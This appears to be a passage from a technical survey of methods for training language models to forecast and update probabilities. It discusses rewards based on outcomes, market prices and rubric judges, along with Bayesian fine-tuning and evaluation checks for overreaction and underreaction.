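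Suppose the evidence supports 70%, and a group's forecasts cluster closely around 70%. Small differences between the forecasts change their Brier scores by an amount proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. The scores are therefore less spread out when the event happens, so dividing by the spread gives those cases too much weight. By their formula, the training pushes the model as if the correct odds were (0.7 / 0.3)², a probability of about 84%. Once the forecasts have risen to 84%, the target is about 93%, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

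In their experiments, the extra step made forecasts too extreme and worsened their Brier scores, but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of the top choice would have missed the fault. A model trained this way would also tend to update too far, since it exaggerates whatever the evidence suggests.

### Market prices and human forecasts as targets

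Outcomes are a noisy training signal. When the true probability is 70%, moving a forecast from 60% to 70% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 on average and worsens it three times in ten. If the training target is instead a market price of 70%, the same move improves the reward by 0.01 every time.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy compared rewarding a model for closeness to the right answer with rewarding it for closeness to a random outcome. In one experiment, a small model solved school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. When the reward depended on the distance from the right answer, the model got about 75% of the problems right. Levy then treated each right answer as a percentage chance, and replaced it with 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the model got about 65% right, slightly worse than with no reward for accuracy.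 Models that Levy trained on the outcomes of real questions ended up answering 50% to everything.

Training on current prices from 512 Polymarket questions worked better than training on outcomes. It brought the forecasts of a model with 1.5 billion parameters closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. But Levy measured accuracy by closeness to market prices, so the model learned to agree with the market but may not have predicted events better. Outcome training can also work, as it did with larger models for Mantic and for Ye and colleagues. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted dividing by the standard deviation in the outcome experiments and said this weakened their results.

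The trained models also remained easy to mislead. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by 11 July 2025. A news summary incorrectly stated that, under the question's rules, it already had. The model should have checked this claim, but it answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

Training a model to match market prices can work even when traders have information the model lacks. Suppose the model's evidence supports 60%, but the traders' extra information moves the price to 80% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. The model gets closest to the price on average by reporting 60%, which is correct. But the model also learns any consistent error in the prices. If traders overprice such events by 5 points, it will learn to report 65%.

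Training on crowd averages would also teach a model bad timing. A crowd average absorbs news gradually, so a model that copied it would learn to spread a single justified update over a week or more. Individual superforecasters' forecasts don't have this problem, but they contain personal errors, and current models may already know the answers to the old tournament questions.

A developer can combine outcomes and market prices in the reward. If the outcome has weight a and the market price m has weight 1 − a, a model whose evidence supports probability p earns the highest expected reward by reporting ap + (1 − a)m. With equal weights, a model whose evidence supports 80% should report 70% when the market is at 60%. The mixture reduces noise but pulls the model towards the market even when the model is right. The developer could start with prices and reduce their weight during training.

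### Rewarding the reasoning behind an update

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, reward the quality of the research and reasoning instead of the outcome. Their system can pause its research at any point to write a belief state containing its probabilities, evidence, search history and next steps. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the system continues from the belief state.

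Each stretch of research between belief states gets its own reward. Another model, GLM-5.2, scores the stretch from 0 to 2 on each of 15 criteria, without knowing the outcome. A serious violation, such as an invented fact, replaces the whole score with −1. One criterion is whether a change in the forecast matches the direction of genuinely new evidence and is proportional to its strength. Keeping the old forecast can get full marks on this criterion if nothing relevant has appeared, and an unsupported jump gets zero. Under another criterion, the judge should not treat reports that share a source as independent. The reward therefore doesn't favour small or frequent updates, although proportionality accounts for only a fifteenth of the normal score.

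Chai and colleagues first trained Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, on examples of good belief states, then applied the rubric using two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The table shows Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Version of Qwen3.6 | Polymarket, 126 questions | ForecastBench, 229 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no belief states | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Untrained, with belief states | 0.193 | – |
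| Trained on examples | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Examples, then rubric with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Examples, then rubric with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |

The rubric produced most of the gain on ForecastBench, but the Polymarket score had mostly improved before the rubric was introduced. The market itself scored 0.134 on the Polymarket questions. When the researchers used the rubric without belief states and gave one reward for the whole session, PPO barely changed the ForecastBench score and worsened the Polymarket score.

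The researchers also scored the probability in each belief state. With PPO, the average Brier score improved between the first and last belief states, from 0.177 to 0.147 on Polymarket and from 0.200 to 0.160 on ForecastBench. With GRPO, the model's average confidence in its favoured answer on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. The reward for proportional updates evidently didn't stop the model from becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. The paper doesn't give the same figures for the model before rubric training, so these results don't show whether the rubric improved updating.

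One case shows why a penalty on large changes would be harmful. Asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a particular week, the PPO model found a reported high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, checked when that was, and found a market price that favoured no. Its forecast fell to 58%, then 47% and finally 45%, and the question resolved no. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the best-scoring first revision would have been to 71% instead of 58%.

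A rubric gives feedback without waiting for events, but the quality of that feedback depends on the judge. If the judge overrates weak evidence, the model will learn to do so too. It may also learn to write convincing explanations for updates of the wrong size. Chai and colleagues prove that scoring each stretch reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, but the proof assumes that the judge's scores correctly predict the eventual reward.

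### Copying a larger model's research

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples. In the Forecast-Dojo paper, Ye and colleagues recorded a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as it researched and forecast the same 1,028 events that AlphaBet later used. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the complete records, including the searches and reasoning.

On the 230 later events, the smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 on the 0-to-2 scale (95% interval for the improvement 0.139 to 0.214). Its use of research tools rose from 1.4 calls per forecast to 3.7. Dividing the probability equally among the possible answers would have scored 0.771, so the training took the model from much worse than an uninformed guess to slightly better than one. On yes-or-no questions, the trained model scored 0.539, still worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by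 always answering 50%.

The smaller model learned to do more research and make less serious errors, but Ye and colleagues report only its overall accuracy, so it's unclear whether it learned to update. Like a model that copies market prices, it can also pick up its teacher's mistakes, including any tendency to change forecasts too little or too much.

### Training on problems with a known answer

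In an artificial task, the training target can be the correct belief itself. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user prefers, and tries again with new flights. Over five rounds, the model should infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The standard is a program that applies Bayes' rule to all 624 possible sets of preferences.

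The researchers trained some models on the user's actual choices and others on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. Guessing would score 33%, and the Bayesian program scored 81%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 61% | 76% |
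| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses probably worked better than training on the right answers because the guesses depended only on information available to the model. In the first round, nothing in the evidence explains why a user chose flight 2, so training on that choice is like training a forecaster on a single coin flip.

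In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models had learned more than surface behaviour. The Bayesian-trained Gemma agreed with the program's best choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers could also recover the user's likely preferences more accurately from the Bayesian-trained model's internal activity than from the other model's. Transferring its beliefs about those preferences to the other model gave that model part of the advantage.

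Qiu and colleagues found that the skill carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online. These tasks still require inferring one person's stable preferences from a few choices. A forecaster following a ceasefire has to judge how strong each report is and whether it repeats an earlier one, and a model doesn't learn to do either from the flight task.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, corrected one updating error, overreaction in forecasts of number series. Each value in a series equals the previous one multiplied by a fixed number between 0 and 1, plus random noise. The model, Qwen3-32B, forecasts the next two values, sees the first, and forecasts again, so it forecasts the second value twice. The researchers regressed the error in the later forecast on the change from the earlier one. A negative slope means forecasts the model had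 raised tended to be too high.

When past values carried no information about the next one, the slope was −0.456, so a forecast that rose by 10 ended up about 4.6 too high on average. Prompting made little difference: the slope was −0.472 when the model was told to be a rational investor and −0.438 when it was warned about extrapolation. Training on about 30,000 examples of the mathematically correct forecast brought the slope to −0.073, which was not significantly different from zero. Random errors in the forecasts also produce a negative slope, so part of the improvement may have come from a reduction in those errors.

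The new test series came from the same family as the training series. Gao and colleagues also corrected extrapolation in stock-return forecasts, but they did it by training on past returns. This shows the method works on another problem when the developer has suitable data, but not that a model trained on artificial series will stop overreacting to share prices, let alone to political news.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models for consistency without needing the correct answer. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the models' probabilities shouldn't drift on average, but they did over roughly the first five answers. Adding a training penalty for this drift substantially reduced it without loss of accuracy.

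Penalising predictable drift is much safer than penalising every large change, because an honest forecaster's next update is unpredictable however large it is. But a model that ignores all evidence also has no drift, so training has to reward accuracy too. Kim and colleagues tested the penalty only on repeated answers, not on news.

### Checking a trained system

The test questions should open after the last training question has closed. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, excludes events that were open across the date separating the training and test sets, and keeps all markets about one event in the same set. Otherwise, a model could learn the result of an election from a training question and use it to answer a test question.

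A developer should then run the system before and after training on the same saved evidence and dates, and compare first and last forecasts, update size and frequency, noise between runs, excess volatility, and the multiplier k that would have given the best last forecasts. If updates have become smaller because first forecasts have improved, k should stay near 1 and the Brier score should improve from the first date onward. If k has risen well above 1, training has probably made the system update too little.

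Average scores can hide underreaction, so the developer should also pick cases where strong evidence calls for a large move, regardless of how the questions resolved. Suppose a system at 30% reads an official announcement with a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. It should move to 80% at once and stay there if the next date brings no news. A system that moves only to 63% and then drifts up to 74% has learned to take small steps at the expense of accuracy. The set should also include dramatic reports that are false, old or irrelevant under the question's rules. Otherwise, a system that moves 50 points for every striking headline would pass.
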